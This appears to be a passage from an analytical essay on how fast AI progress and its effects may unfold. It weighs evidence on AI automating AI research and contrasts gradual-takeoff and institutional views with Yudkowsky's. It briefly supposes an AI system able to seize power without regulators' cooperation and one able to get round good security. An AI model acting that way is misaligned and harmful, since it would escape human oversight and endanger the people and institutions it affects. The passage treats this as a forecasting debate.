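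The faster improvement in Anthropic's models since late 2025 is also weaker evidence of feedback than it seems. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began improving faster in 2024, when coding agents were not good enough to explain the change. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, at different times. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same advance, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. If AI feedback were the main cause, we would expect further acceleration at both companies.

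The 2026 evidence on this question favours Christiano so far. AI is taking over AI research in stages, and imperfect systems are already useful for it. This evidence doesn't show what will happen when agents can do the remaining work, especially choosing which ideas to pursue, which OpenAI says people still do. If judgement is the last bottleneck, progress could speed up sharply once AI has it.

### Do institutions set the pace?

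Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Their claim is about impact, so a sudden rise in test scores would not refute it.

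They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results on mathematics and programming fit this, as does OpenAI's continued reliance on people to judge ideas. The small effect of AI on national productivity also supports their view that adoption takes time. But the effect would also be small if AI were not yet good enough for most work, and the rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that this was a large part of the explanation until recently.

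Like proponents of a gradual takeoff, Yudkowsky expects rules and slow organisations to keep AI from quickly changing much of the economy, including medicine, housing and transport. They disagree about whether AI could have drastic effects without those organisations' cooperation. A regulator can delay a self-driving car by withholding a licence, but an AI system capable of seizing power could act without one.

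The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks is a small example of AI having an effect without a regulator approving it or a company reorganising around it. Harmful uses like this can therefore spread faster than beneficial ones. However, Britain's cyber agency said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, which supports Kapoor and his colleagues' main recommendation of making society more resilient. Resilience would be much weaker protection against an AI system able to find ways around good security. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether such a system will appear with little warning.
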